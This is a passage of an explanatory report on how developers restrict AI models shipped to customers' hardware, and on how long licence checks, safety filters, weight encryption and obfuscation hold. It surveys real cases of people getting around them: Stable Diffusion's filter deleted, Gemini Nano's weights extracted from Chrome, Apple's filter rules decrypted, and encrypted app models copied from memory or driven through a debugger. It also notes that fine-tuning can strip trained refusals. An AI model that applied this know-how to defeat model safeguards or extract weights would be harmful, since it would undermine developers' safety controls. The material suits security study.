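# Controlling how users run a distributed AI model: restricted inference software and how long it holds

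## What it means to ship a model and keep control of it

An AI developer that wants other people to use its model can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. It can also give customers a copy that runs on their own hardware, inside software or electronics meant to limit what they can do with it. This third option, restricted local deployment, closely resembles digital rights management (DRM), the technology film studios and game publishers use to limit what buyers can do with their copies. The question of how long such limits hold against a customer who wants to remove them is old in computer security but fairly new for AI.

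A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit a very large set of examples. The weights and the architecture, the fixed plan for combining them with an input, together determine what the model does. The weights are stored in a file, which does nothing until a separate program, the inference software, loads it. This software turns the user's text or image into numbers, carries out the calculation and turns the result back into an answer. Anyone who holds the weights in usable form can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on examples of their own choosing. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can still change the model's behaviour considerably.

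Model weights are worth guarding because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They also need the architecture, but they may be able to infer it from the weights. These figures are old for the field, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts.

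### Three ways to give access

In a cloud service, the user sends inputs and receives outputs but never holds the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this as the standard case of structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled interaction without getting the means to rebuild or alter it. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI sorted possible uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social-media posts. It could enforce these rules because it could see the traffic. It could also cap the number of queries or change its decisions later. Shevlane's shorter post, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this ability to change course with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent,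 they are already irreversible. A developer that finds its cloud model doing damage can still withdraw it.

A developer that publishes the weights gives all of this up. Researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model and companies can build on it, but nobody can withdraw it. As RAND observed, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

In restricted local deployment, the weights sit on the user's hardware, but the user is supposed to reach them only through inference software or a chip that the developer chooses. This is difficult, according to Shevlane, because a model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that writes essays or sorts posts. A cloud service keeps the file on remote hardware and gives users only the tool, while a local product has to separate the two inside one machine. The line between cloud and local deployment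 is not perfectly sharp. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, is motivated by the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also run models on hardware they do not physically control. In those cases the developer worries about the hardware's owner and other tenants, whereas in local deployment it worries about its own customer.

### Use controls and modification controls

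Shevlane divided the limits a developer can set into two kinds. Use controls govern who may run the model, for what, and with which inputs and outputs. Some are built into the software, such as a second model that filters the first one's answers, and others are procedures. To stop people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet its customers and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. Modification and reproduction controls (modification controls, for short) stop users from escaping the use controls by changing the model or building their own version of it.

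Even excellent use controls fail without modification controls. If a developer publishes everything, a user who wants a missing capability can fine-tune it back in, much as users of open-weight models remove trained refusals, and a user who dislikes the output filter can delete it from the code. Someone with the training data and enough computing power can rerun the training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Vetting fails too, because a vetted customer can pass the file to an unvetted one. Holding back a component, as Microsoft's researchers did with the code that produced text from their chatbot DialoGPT, mostly stops only the less persistent users.

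DRM engineers had separately reached much the same view. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, lists four things a DRM system must ensure. The customer's player must obey the rules in the licence, and the customer must be unable to strip the encryption and send the file to someone else, clone the player onto another machine, or separate the rules from the content. Only the first requirement is a use control, and the other three keep it in force.

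Local deployment suffers most on modification controls, and Shevlane called the whole undertaking "an uphill struggle". The developer has no direct way to monitor what people do with a local copy. It can require a licence key that expires, which in theory lets it revoke access, but he expected this to be less secure than its cloud equivalent, which makes sense because the check runs on the user's own machine. The user can also try to fine-tune the model, extract some of its layers, or train a new model on its outputs (distillation). A cloud developer can slow distillation by limiting queries, but a local copy without an enforceable quota will answer as many as the hardware can handle.

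Shevlane listed some countermeasures from what he described as a small technical literature, including encrypted weights and models that stop working properly when someone alters them. He reported no trials of his own and no count of broken products. He based his judgement on the structure of the situation, which has not changed since 2022, but we can't determine from structure alone how hard it is to keep control of a shipped model.

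### Why developers ship local copies anyway

Some models must run where there is no reliable connection. Shevlane's example is a self-driving car, which has to keep working when it enters a tunnel. Even with a good connection, running a model locally can be faster and more private, which is partly why phones carry small models such as Google's Gemini Nano. Some organisations are not allowed to send their data to someone else's servers, or choose not to. Governments and regulated companies use the word "sovereignty" for keeping the data, and preferably the machines, under their own control.

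This demand now extends well beyond small models. Shirodkar (2025), a Google vice-president, announced in April 2025 that the company's Gemini models would run on customers' own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first proprietary frontier model offered this way, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic did not support it for their latest models. Early adopters included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, described two versions. In the connected version, Google manages the software on the customer's hardware. The air-gapped version has no connection to outside networks and runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies. Google gives security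 and compliance as the reason for that hardware, but supplying it also makes sense as a way to protect the model. Google cannot monitor an air-gapped customer or cut off its access remotely, so any protection for the weights has to be built into the system it supplies.

The other motive for restricting a model is revenue. According to *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on devices such as cars and medical instruments, manufacturers increasingly treat the model as an asset to license, with DRM that counts devices or even single uses. The motive affects how long the restrictions must hold. A company that wants licence fees may tolerate a break in the third year, but one that fears misuse cannot, unless everyone has an equally capable model by then.

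### The customer as adversary

Ordinary encryption protects a message sent between two people who trust each other, but in restricted local deployment the user who receives the model is also the opponent. She owns the machine and must be able to run the model on it, so everything the machine needs to do that, including any key that unlocks the weights, must either already be in equipment she controls or arrive there when the model runs.

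Bruce Schneier's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (2000) argued that attempts to control what a user does with data assume a kind of trust that does not exist in the real world. Schneier was writing about music, e-books, self-deleting e-mail and online games, but his reasoning applies to distributed AI models with little adjustment. The owner of a computer can watch a program run, take it apart and disable the security code. According to Schneier, the manufacturer can only make this harder.

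Models have one advantage over films for the developer, which is that people can use a model without receiving its weights, whereas they can't watch a film without receiving all of it. But on ordinary hardware, the processor needs the weights in usable form while it computes, and the machine's owner can read them then. *LoREnc* (2026), a scheme for encrypting on-device models, assumes that users can inspect both the memory and the stored weights. This exposure explains the interest in trusted execution environments, which are processor areas whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A fully secure container for weights has yet to be built. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 specialists to rank work the field should take up, placed a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance.

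"The owner" can mean very different people. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses that scale. For products in customers' hands, it is more convenient to sort owners into four types.

The ordinary user wants a forbidden answer or a spare copy and will not do technical work to get it. Almost any countermeasure stops this person, as Schneier conceded. The skilled hobbyist has tools, time and not much money, and often sees a restriction as a challenge. Hobbyists are dangerous to a developer because they publish their methods. Once one of them releases a point-and-click tool, ordinary users can get around the same restriction without technical skill.

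A commercial rival can pay for engineers and laboratory equipment. It wants the weights, or a working equivalent, for its own product, and has good reason to hide how it got them. Courts can reach it through its address and bank account, which they can't do with an anonymous hobbyist. A state has more money, staff and equipment. RAND described state operations in which dedicated teams tailor their research to a single target. It noted that these teams reuse tools from earlier operations, so the next attack costs them much less than its market price suggests.

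RAND considered weights held inside an AI company and listed 38 ways to reach them, from stolen passwords and bribed staff to armed break-ins. Many of these would give an attacker the access that a customer running the model locally already has. RAND also assumed that the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, makes copying easier to notice or prevent. That helps a company watching its own network but does little for one whose model file is already on the customer's disks.

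Schneier's bluntest claim was that "nothing works" against the skilled attacker. This is too strong as a forecast, and Schneier allows in the same article that secure hardware might slow professionals down by a few years, which may be all a developer needs. So it is worth asking how long each protection lasts, and against whom.

### When a restriction holds

Four measures make it possible to answer that question. One is time to first break, which runs from a product's release to the first known success against it. That success can be an escape from the use controls or an extraction of the weights, in which someone obtains the weights or a working equivalent without permission. The two need separate entries because one can happen without the other. Time to first break overstates the strength of the defence in two ways. First, rivals and states do not announce their successes. Many of the national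 security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Second, a product may remain unbroken because nobody wants what it protects. Biddle and colleagues found that existing DRM systems typically protected content for "months to years", but added that the content had mostly been of minimal interest and was also available unprotected.

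Cost and skill cover the money, equipment and expertise that a break requires. Repeating a break can take far less of these than the first break did, so the third measure is whether the break is a class break. Schneier's *Class Breaks* (2017) explains the term using door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and someone who picks one may still fail on another of the same design. An attacker can find a flaw in electronic hotel locks that lets him make a key card for every door, and if he publishes his software, anyone can do the same. A class break therefore works on every copy of a product, and people without skill can use it once somebody has found it. Biddle and colleagues called the same weakness "break-once, break everywhere".

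This measure is harder to apply to models because copies of a product normally contain the same weights. An attacker who extracts the weights from one machine has a file that runs anywhere and doesn't need to attack another. Extraction from one machine can therefore have the same effect as a class break, even if the method is slow, delicate and useless on any other unit.

The last measure is whether the developer can restore the protection after someone breaks it. DRM engineers build systems that they can update after deployment, a property Biddle and colleagues call renewability. An update can fix a vulnerability in the inference software on every machine that accepts it, but it cannot retrieve weights that have already been extracted. Once that happens, the developer can only protect its next model better.

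Two hypothetical products show how a protection can do well on some measures and badly on others. One company sells its model with a software filter on the answers. Within a week a hobbyist finds a way around the filter and posts a tool that anyone can use, and a day later the company releases an update that blocks it. The filter did badly on time and cost, and the attack was a class break, but the repair was quick. Another company sells its model in a sealed appliance. After two years a well-equipped laboratory extracts the weights from a single unit, using a technique that few others could repeat. The appliance did well on time and cost, and the technique was not a class break, but if the laboratory posts the weights, no update can undo the leak.

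## Checks and filters in the software around the model

The simplest restriction on a shipped model is a test in the inference software. Before running the model, the program can require a licence key, check the type of graphics card, or compare the user's task with an approved list. It can also run the model first, filter the answer, and display only what passes. In both cases, the test either passes or fails, and the program stops if it fails.

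The model's weights produce the same output from the same input whether or not the program first checks for a licence key. Someone who controls the machine can therefore edit the program to ignore the result of the check, and the rest will work as before.

If the weights file is readable, the user can also open it in another program instead of modifying the original one. Most inference software is general-purpose and can run any model whose file format and architecture it supports. Developers share formats to avoid writing new software for each model. The licence check and the output filter are part of the original program, so switching programs avoids both at once, however hard each would have been to remove.

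A developer can make this harder by encrypting the model file, as Apple's Core ML framework lets app makers do, or by moving the licence check to its own server, as some game publishers do. But several well-known products have used much weaker protections.

### A missing component and a fussy installer

Microsoft researchers released the language model DialoGPT in November 2019. They trained it on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, *DialoGPT*, 2019). They published the training code and the weights for three model sizes, but withheld the decoder. A language model's raw output is a probability for every possible next token. The decoder picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Without a decoder, users can rate possible replies with the model but can't generate one.

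Microsoft offered the decoder and a live demonstration by invitation only because, according to the download page, the model sometimes produced "moderately toxic/inappropriate responses" even with a filtered training set.

However, a decoder can work with more than one model. DialoGPT shares its design with OpenAI's GPT-2, and its files load in the same way in Transformers, a free software library from the company Hugging Face. By 6 January 2020, Microsoft's download page listed several decoders written by outsiders. The project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), also pointed readers to a ten-line script from the Hugging Face team. The restriction had lasted at most a little over two months. Users could now run the complete chatbot, which could produce the offensive replies that had worried Microsoft.

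Microsoft doesn't seem to have tried very hard to prevent this. It linked to the outside decoders and disclaimed responsibility for what they generated. According to the project page, a major motive for the release was to let researchers investigate offensive output, which would be hard to do without generating some. Holding back the decoder probably shifted responsibility to users more than it controlled what they did.

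The next case had a commercial motive. In April 2020 Nvidia released RTX Voice, a free program that uses AI to remove background noise from calls. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Unveils RTX Voice, AI-based Audio Noise-Cancellation Software* (2020) listed a graphics card from Nvidia's RTX 20 series among the requirements. Nvidia said this was because the program used Tensor cores, circuits in those cards that speed up neural network arithmetic. The installer stopped if the computer had an older card.

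About a week after the release, a member of the Guru3D forum found that the program ran on older cards once this check was bypassed. Liu reported in *Nvidia RTX Voice Works Fine On Non-RTX GPUs* that it worked for that user on a GTX 1080 and a Titan V. Others apparently got it working on cards throughout the GTX 10 and 16 series, with mixed results on the 900 series. In its own test, Ars Technica found that the feature worked "perfectly well" on older GTX-level cards. Users could run the noise filter without buying a new card, extracting the model or understanding how it worked.

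Liu expected Nvidia to block the workaround, but the company eventually dropped the restriction. About a year after the launch, Tom's Hardware noticed that official support went back to the GTX 600 series. Nvidia's updated setup guide, *NVIDIA RTX Voice* (Delgado Cabrera, 2020), confirms that the program runs on any GeForce, Quadro or Titan card. A hardware check can be technically justified, since a model may run too slowly on a weak machine to be useful. In this case the older cards could handle the program, so the check mainly gave people a reason to buy newer ones.

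### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with weights that anyone could download and a filter for explicit pictures. The filter converted each finished image into a list of numbers and compared it with stored lists representing forbidden concepts. If any match was close enough, the filter replaced the image with a black one. The developers published the stored numbers but not the words they stood for, so users could run the filter without knowing which concepts it blocked.

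In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues showed that it was easy to generate disturbing pictures that passed the filter, then worked out what its hidden concepts were. The filter was meant to block sexual content but didn't cover violence, gore and similar material, so users could generate violent pictures without removing it.

A user who wanted sexual output could get around the filter without much difficulty. The program was open source, so anyone with a little programming knowledge could delete the filter, and the weights would also run in software that had never contained one. Time to first break means little here because users could remove the filter from the day of release.

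Keeping a filter's contents secret makes more sense in a cloud service than in a model users run themselves. Cloud users can't remove the filter, so their best option may be to look for requests just outside its limits, which is easier if they know exactly what it blocks. A user who can delete the filter has no reason to study it. With Stable Diffusion, secrecy mostly hindered people who wanted the filter to work. Rando and colleagues pointed out that developers who built the model into their own products could not easily tell what the filter missed, or improve it. They argued that future releases should document their safety measures fully so that outsiders could contribute.

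### Gemini Nano outside Chrome

Unlike the makers of Stable Diffusion, Google had not published the weights of Gemini Nano. In May 2024 it announced that it would build the model into the Chrome browser. Developers could apply to an early preview programme, and others soon found they could reach the model through Canary, an experimental version of Chrome. Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024) described how the browser downloaded a model of roughly 2 GB once the user changed two hidden settings. The model then ran without an internet connection.

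The weights were circulating separately from Chrome by 25 June, when Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) mentioned an unofficial copy extracted from the browser. This was less than two months after Google's announcement and only weeks after people had spotted the feature in Canary.

Google had already released software that could run the extracted copy of Gemini Nano. PromptLayer's *gemini-nano*, a catalogue entry that closely follows the uploader's description, lists the copy as loadable through MediaPipe, Google's open-source framework for running models on users' devices. In *Large Language Models On-Device with MediaPipe and TensorFlow Lite*, Google had invited developers to use that framework with any weights that fitted a supported architecture. The same post explains that AICore, the Android system service through which apps reach Gemini Nano, comes with safety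 filters. Someone who loads only the weights into a general framework gets no such filters unless they add them.

Users could now run a copy of Gemini Nano outside Chrome without filling in an application form or changing browser settings. According to Browsertech Digest, the model came in versions of 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Android Authority's reporter noted that an ordinary mid-range PC could run larger models such as Meta's Llama 3. The extracted copy was therefore of limited value, because anyone who could run it could have used a stronger open-weight model instead.

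By 2026 Chrome was downloading Gemini Nano onto suitable desktop computers by default. The installed model takes up about 4 GB, and the download needs about 20 GB of free space (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*). A reporter found the weights file in a hidden but otherwise ordinary folder on a Mac and deleted the folder, but the file came back several minutes later (Engadget, *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*).

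That spring, the public complained that users couldn't keep the model off their machines. Google's reply appeared in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). It discussed disk space and a setting that the company had begun rolling out in February to let users remove the model, but it did not mention extraction.

Chrome still runs checks before it starts Gemini Nano, but most of them concern the computer. According to Google's *The Prompt API*, the computer needs a supported operating system, enough free storage, and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or a main processor with at least four cores and 16 GB of RAM. Chrome also measures the graphics processor's speed and chooses a larger or smaller version of the model to match, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025).

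Chrome now places little restriction on who may use its built-in model, Gemini Nano. Chrome 148, released on 5 May 2026, lets any web page send the model instructions, according to Shopifreaks' *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* (2026). TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns that a site can do this without asking the user and as many times as it likes. Chrome does check for user activity before the first download, but Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, found that other software on the computer could fake this activity or bypass the check.

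The main remaining restriction is that the model runs only in Google's own browser. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, the inference code is in a closed component. Linux distributors' builds of Chromium (the open-source project on which Chrome is built) leave this component out, so they never download the model, however powerful the computer. This stops other browsers from offering Gemini Nano as a standard feature, but it does not hide the file on a computer that has Chrome. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* also offered outside developers a preview of the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome. Engadget's reporter did not try to run the 2026 file elsewhere, so the 2024 copy remains the clearer example of a model being taken out of the browser.

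Google can replace the model in the browser at any time. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, and every update downloads the complete model again. Google can't replace the copy that someone extracted in 2024, but that copy loses value as newer models appear.

Google may also have less reason to guard the weights in future, because it is testing open-weight models in place of Gemini Nano. In June 2026 PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting in Canary that switches all of Chrome's built-in AI functions to one such model, Gemma 4. On Android, Google is testing Gemini Nano 4, which is derived from Gemma 4. It has also let developers try Gemma 4 itself through AICore on supported phones. In that preview, a phone that fails the device check can still run the model through a separate app, perhaps more slowly.

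### Apple's decrypted filter rules

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, uses a model on the device for many tasks. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) gives the model's size as about 3 billion parameters and lists content filtering among Apple's safeguards. Some of the material around the model was readable early on. In August 2024, Willison (2024) quoted prompts that Apple had written for its models, including one that seemed to belong to a safety filter for image requests. The model was instructed to label each request safe or unsafe and to list the categories that an unsafe request violated, such as drugs, hate or weapons.

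Apple encrypted another set of safety files. In July 2025 a pseudonymous developer decrypted them and published the contents, which were largely rules about particular words and phrases. On Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one reader noticed that a single file combined many rules about death with others that enforced the correct capitalisation of Apple's brand names. Another was surprised that "unalive", a common online euphemism for killing or suicide, did not seem to be on the list. These were casual observations, so they don't show how well the whole filter worked.

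Apple Intelligence went on general release in October 2024, about nine months before the rules became public. Someone may have decrypted them earlier and kept quiet. Encryption probably kept the rules secret for longer than plain text would have, but the device has to decrypt them before it can apply them, as it does with weights.

A person who can see the list of blocked words can choose different ones, at least until Apple changes the list. The release did not show that anyone had switched the filter off, and it did not contain the model's weights, which on a Mac are part of a much larger body of data. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) found that a Mac running macOS 15.5 with AI enabled loaded 23 extra cryptexes, a type of sealed disk image, and that the images mounted during this process came to 7.2 GB. A key that opens the word list doesn't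 necessarily open anything else. The published files are not evidence that Apple's model leaked, though some accounts of the episode might leave that impression.

Apple has since given people more ways to use the model without giving them the weights. In September 2025, it announced that app developers could call the on-device model from their own apps, offline and free of charge (Apple, 2025). macOS 27 adds a command-line tool and a Python kit, which *Foundation Models from Python* (Crosley, 2026) describes as a way to script the model and build tests for it. A user who only wants to send text to the model from another program no longer has a reason to break into it.

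The model Apple offers has also grown. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, reports that the larger of Apple's two on-device models has 20 billion parameters, of which between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time. Simon wanted to know how it was built, but Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he opened none of the model files. He recorded which parts of them the Mac read, how much memory and power the model used, and how it answered. A careful researcher can learn a good deal this way without breaching the licence. Simon deliberately did not test the technical protections, which are the only barrier to someone who ignores the licence.

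### What a default is worth

A check of this kind sets the default for people who never try to change it. Gizmodo's *The Tiny AI Model That Lives Inside the Chrome Browser Hallucinates* describes a reporter's attempt in May 2026 to use Gemini Nano as a chatbot, a use Google had not intended. At first Chrome would not run it. The reporter had to find a third-party website and change several browser settings that the site called experimental. After that, he could chat with the model even with the Wi-Fi off. A determined user could get past the check this way, but someone who had never heard of the website would have gone on using Chrome as Google intended.

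The other products took a similar amount of effort to work around. A DialoGPT user needed a short script, and an RTX Voice user had to find and follow a forum post. None of these accounts reports how many people did so, so we can't say what share of users stay with a default. That share probably depends on how badly people want what the default blocks and whether someone has already packaged the workaround. The website that Gizmodo used, for example, handled most of the steps for its visitors.

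The value of a default also depends on the harm the developer wants to prevent. A filter that keeps explicit pictures away from people who didn't ask for them does its job even though anyone with some technical skill can turn it off. It is much less useful when the concern is that one person will use the model for something dangerous, because that person is the one most likely to turn it off.

Microsoft, Nvidia and Google risked little by using weak checks. Their models were small, and in two of the three cases the company later gave users what they had already taken. A developer that ships a large, expensive model would be foolish to leave the model file readable and rely on the program around it for protection.

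## Encrypting and obfuscating the weights

A developer who doesn't want to leave a readable model file on the customer's disk can encrypt it. Encryption makes the file look like random data, and only a program with the right key can turn it back. The usual method is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which nobody knows how to break in practice if the key stays secret. AES is also fast. In *SoK*, a review of ways to extract models from devices and to prevent extraction, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that a Pixel 6 phone could decrypt a 1 MB model with AES in 0.02 seconds.

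The program has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so the machine's owner can wait until someone runs the model and take the decrypted weights instead of breaking AES.

### From disk to memory

Apple's Core ML, a framework for running models inside apps, protects model weights about as carefully as ordinary software can. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a talk for app developers, describes the steps. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server generates the key, keeps it and sends the developer a copy. Xcode then encrypts the model, which reaches the customer's device still encrypted, either inside the app or as a separate download.

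When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple's server and stores it on the device. It then decrypts the model into memory, leaving the file on disk encrypted. According to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, the developer loads the model like any other. Apple promised only that models would be "encrypted at rest and in transit". Whenever the app has the model open, a usable copy of the weights is in the device's memory.

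The device never has to fetch the key again, so the model can run offline. Apple's server can refuse the key before the model first runs on a device, but Apple can't disable the copy later by withholding the key.

In January 2026, the security consultant Pastuszak tested the scheme by taking an encrypted model file out of an app and trying to decrypt it (*From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, 2026). He worked out much of the file format but did not recover the key, because Apple's DRM system, FairPlay, handles both the key download and the decryption, and its code is heavily obfuscated.

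He then left the file alone and attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a program while it runs, to the app. Through the debugger he could call the model directly with his own inputs. He admitted this was ugly, but it let him use another company's encrypted model without permission. He didn't have the weights, so he still needed the app and a device to run it on. His attempts to get the key had failed, but the encryption didn't stop him from querying the model.

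Unity, a widely used game engine, offers a simpler arrangement. In *Encrypt a model*, Unity tells developers to encrypt the model with a key they choose before distributing the game, and to supply the same key when the game loads the model. The stated aim is to stop people without the key from reading the model from disk. Unity leaves developers to decide where to keep the key.

A game that works offline has to include the decryption key in its own files, possibly disguised. If it fetches the key from a server instead, it still has to keep the key in memory while it decrypts the model. Either way, the key and the decrypted weights are both in the game's memory during loading, and the owner of an ordinary PC can read that memory. If every copy of the game uses the same key, anyone who learns it can decrypt the model file from any copy. Nayan and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had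 found keys packaged in the same apps as the models they were supposed to protect.

A phone maker can at least keep the key away from the app. On Samsung phones, a trusted component derives the key and passes it to a system service, which decrypts the model and runs it for the app, according to Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model*. But Samsung warns that model data can remain in the graphics processor's memory for some time after the app has finished with it.

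A developer could also decrypt the model one layer at a time and wipe each layer after use, so the whole model is never in memory at once. This helps against someone who takes a single snapshot of memory. But most language models use all their weights to produce each token, so someone who records each layer as it is decrypted has the complete model after one token. Decrypting every layer again for each token would also make the model very slow.

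### What researchers found in Android apps

Most of the evidence on how encryption performs in real products comes from small models in phone apps. Nayan and colleagues summarise an early count from 2019, in which Xu and colleagues extracted 211 models from 16,500 Android apps. Only 19.2% of the models were encrypted.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) did a larger study in *Mind Your Weight(s)* and then attacked the protected models. They collected 46,753 popular and recently updated apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. A program searched each app for known machine learning software and for files that looked like models. It then tested how random each file was, because encrypted data, unlike an ordinary model file, has almost no pattern. The researchers checked samples by hand and found few false alarms.

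Of the 1,468 apps found to have models on the device, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted, so anyone could copy the models by downloading and unpacking the app. Apps on the Chinese stores protected their models more often than those on Google Play, where only 26% did.

The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from 82 apps. Their tool monitored each app's memory while the model ran and searched for data in a recognisable model format. They kept it simple to imitate a knowledgeable attacker without exceptional skill. They got the model running in 29 of the apps and recovered it from 18 of those, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). Many of the other apps required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region, so the researchers never got far enough for the model to load.

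One lending app encrypted each of its models, bundled them and encrypted the bundle again. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. Both apps still had their models unencrypted in memory when they used them. Extra layers of encryption make the file harder to decrypt, but they don't hinder an attacker who waits for the app to decrypt the model and then copies it from memory.

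Many app makers had bought their models from the same few suppliers, such as the Chinese company SenseTime, and the 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps. Someone who wanted a particular face-recognition model could therefore attack whichever app containing it was easiest to run. The supplier had no control over how well each customer protected the model.

Stealing a licence was sometimes easier than stealing a model, because a company with a copied licence could use the model without breaking the encryption. The suppliers' software checked for a valid licence before it decrypted anything, but app makers shipped the licence file without protection. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence, including one licence that 12 companies used, and thought this probably meant illegal copying. Face++, another supplier, charged between $50,000 and $200,000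 a year for a licence that worked offline.

The researchers contacted 12 large vendors about the leaks, and five replied. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for hardware that could protect them.

These counts come from apps that are several years old. The models Sun and colleagues recovered were 20 MB or less and did jobs such as recognising faces and reading identity cards. Nayan and colleagues repeated parts of the study on about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found some 16,500 models, of which 48.81% were unencrypted. Many were duplicates, and 33.83% of the roughly 3,000 distinct models were unencrypted. Four years after the first warning, many developers still weren't encrypting their models, although encryption takes only a fraction of a second.

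Nayan and colleagues had recovered 18 models with their attack tool, but it did not recover a complete, usable model from any of the ten encrypted ones they tried. They chose these ten at random from the 27 in formats the tool could handle. Some apps wouldn't work with the tool, some never ran their model, and some required a foreign phone number or bank account. The tool also had trouble detecting the start and end of a model in memory, and it did not recognise newer formats.

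This is good evidence that nobody can easily extract encrypted models from thousands of apps at once, but much weaker evidence that any particular model is safe. Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with encryption. A rival that wanted one company's model could open the bank account, buy the phone number and spend a month learning the format, and it would need to succeed only once.

An attacker can also use a model without extracting it, as Pastuszak did. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research published between 2019 and 2025, describes a 2024 tool called DeMistify that automates this. It finds the parts of an app needed to run the model and writes scripts to operate them from outside, which can also get past licence checks. Its developers reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). Encryption doesn't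 hinder this method much because the app still decrypts the model.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues also found that about half of the defence papers they reviewed dealt with model theft, compared with only a quarter of the attack papers. Researchers have proposed many more protections than they have tried to break, so a design may have no published break because nobody has seriously attacked it. Some researchers have turned to measures that work after the theft. *THEMIS* (2025), for instance, adds a watermark to models already in apps, which can help an owner prove that a copy is stolen but doesn't stop anyone from running it.

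### Making the weights hard to use

If the owner can always reach the decrypted model, the developer can try to obfuscate it, or make it hard to understand. Some inference software removes the text labels that identify each layer of a model. MACE, from the phone maker Xiaomi, can convert a model into program code, so that there is no separate model file to copy. ModelObfuscator, a 2023 design that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, renames the model's components, hides its parameters and disguises its structure. These changes don't affect the model's answers, but they make the app larger.

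Sun and colleagues did not count obfuscated models as protected, arguing that obfuscation may stop an attacker from understanding a model but doesn't stop him from reusing it. The obfuscated model has to produce the right answers on the customer's machine, so a customer who copies it and the software around it can get the right answers on another machine too. Obfuscation is more of an obstacle to someone who wants to fine-tune the model or remove a built-in restriction, since that usually requires knowing which weights do what.

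Weights are also harder to hide than the secrets in ordinary software. A licence check may be only a few lines among millions, so an obfuscator can hide it. A language model's weights are nearly all of its data, and the software spends most of its time running them through a few standard operations. Anyone who sees several gigabytes of numbers going into matrix multiplications can probably guess that they are the weights. A developer can scramble them, but some part of the system must then compensate for the scrambling during the calculation. A user who can inspect that part can learn to reverse the scrambling, so some designs put that part in protected hardware.

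### What theory allows

These are weaknesses of particular methods, and a better one might avoid them. However, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a 2001 paper by Boaz Barak and six colleagues, proved that no method can turn every program into a "virtual black box". A program obfuscated to this standard would reveal nothing to the person holding it except what she could learn by entering inputs and reading the outputs.

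Their proof uses two small programs that share a pair of long, random secret strings, *a* and *b*. The first program, *C*, returns *b* if its input is *a*, and returns 0 for anything else. The second, *D*, takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*:

*C*(*x*) = *b* if *x* = *a*, and 0 otherwise

*D*(*P*) = 1 if *P*(*a*) = *b*, and 0 otherwise

Someone who can only send inputs to *C* and *D* over a network will almost certainly get 0 back from *C* every time, because her chance of guessing *a* is negligible. She also can't give *C* to *D*, because *D* needs a program's code and she has never seen *C*'s. As far as she can tell, *C* might be a program that always returns 0.

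Now suppose she has obfuscated copies of both programs. Even if she understands neither, the obfuscated *C* still returns *b* when its input is *a*, so when she gives it to *D*, she gets back 1. If *C* had been a program that always returns 0, she would have got back 0. She has therefore learned something about *C* that she could not have learned from queries over the network, however many she sent, and she did so without undoing any of the obfuscation.

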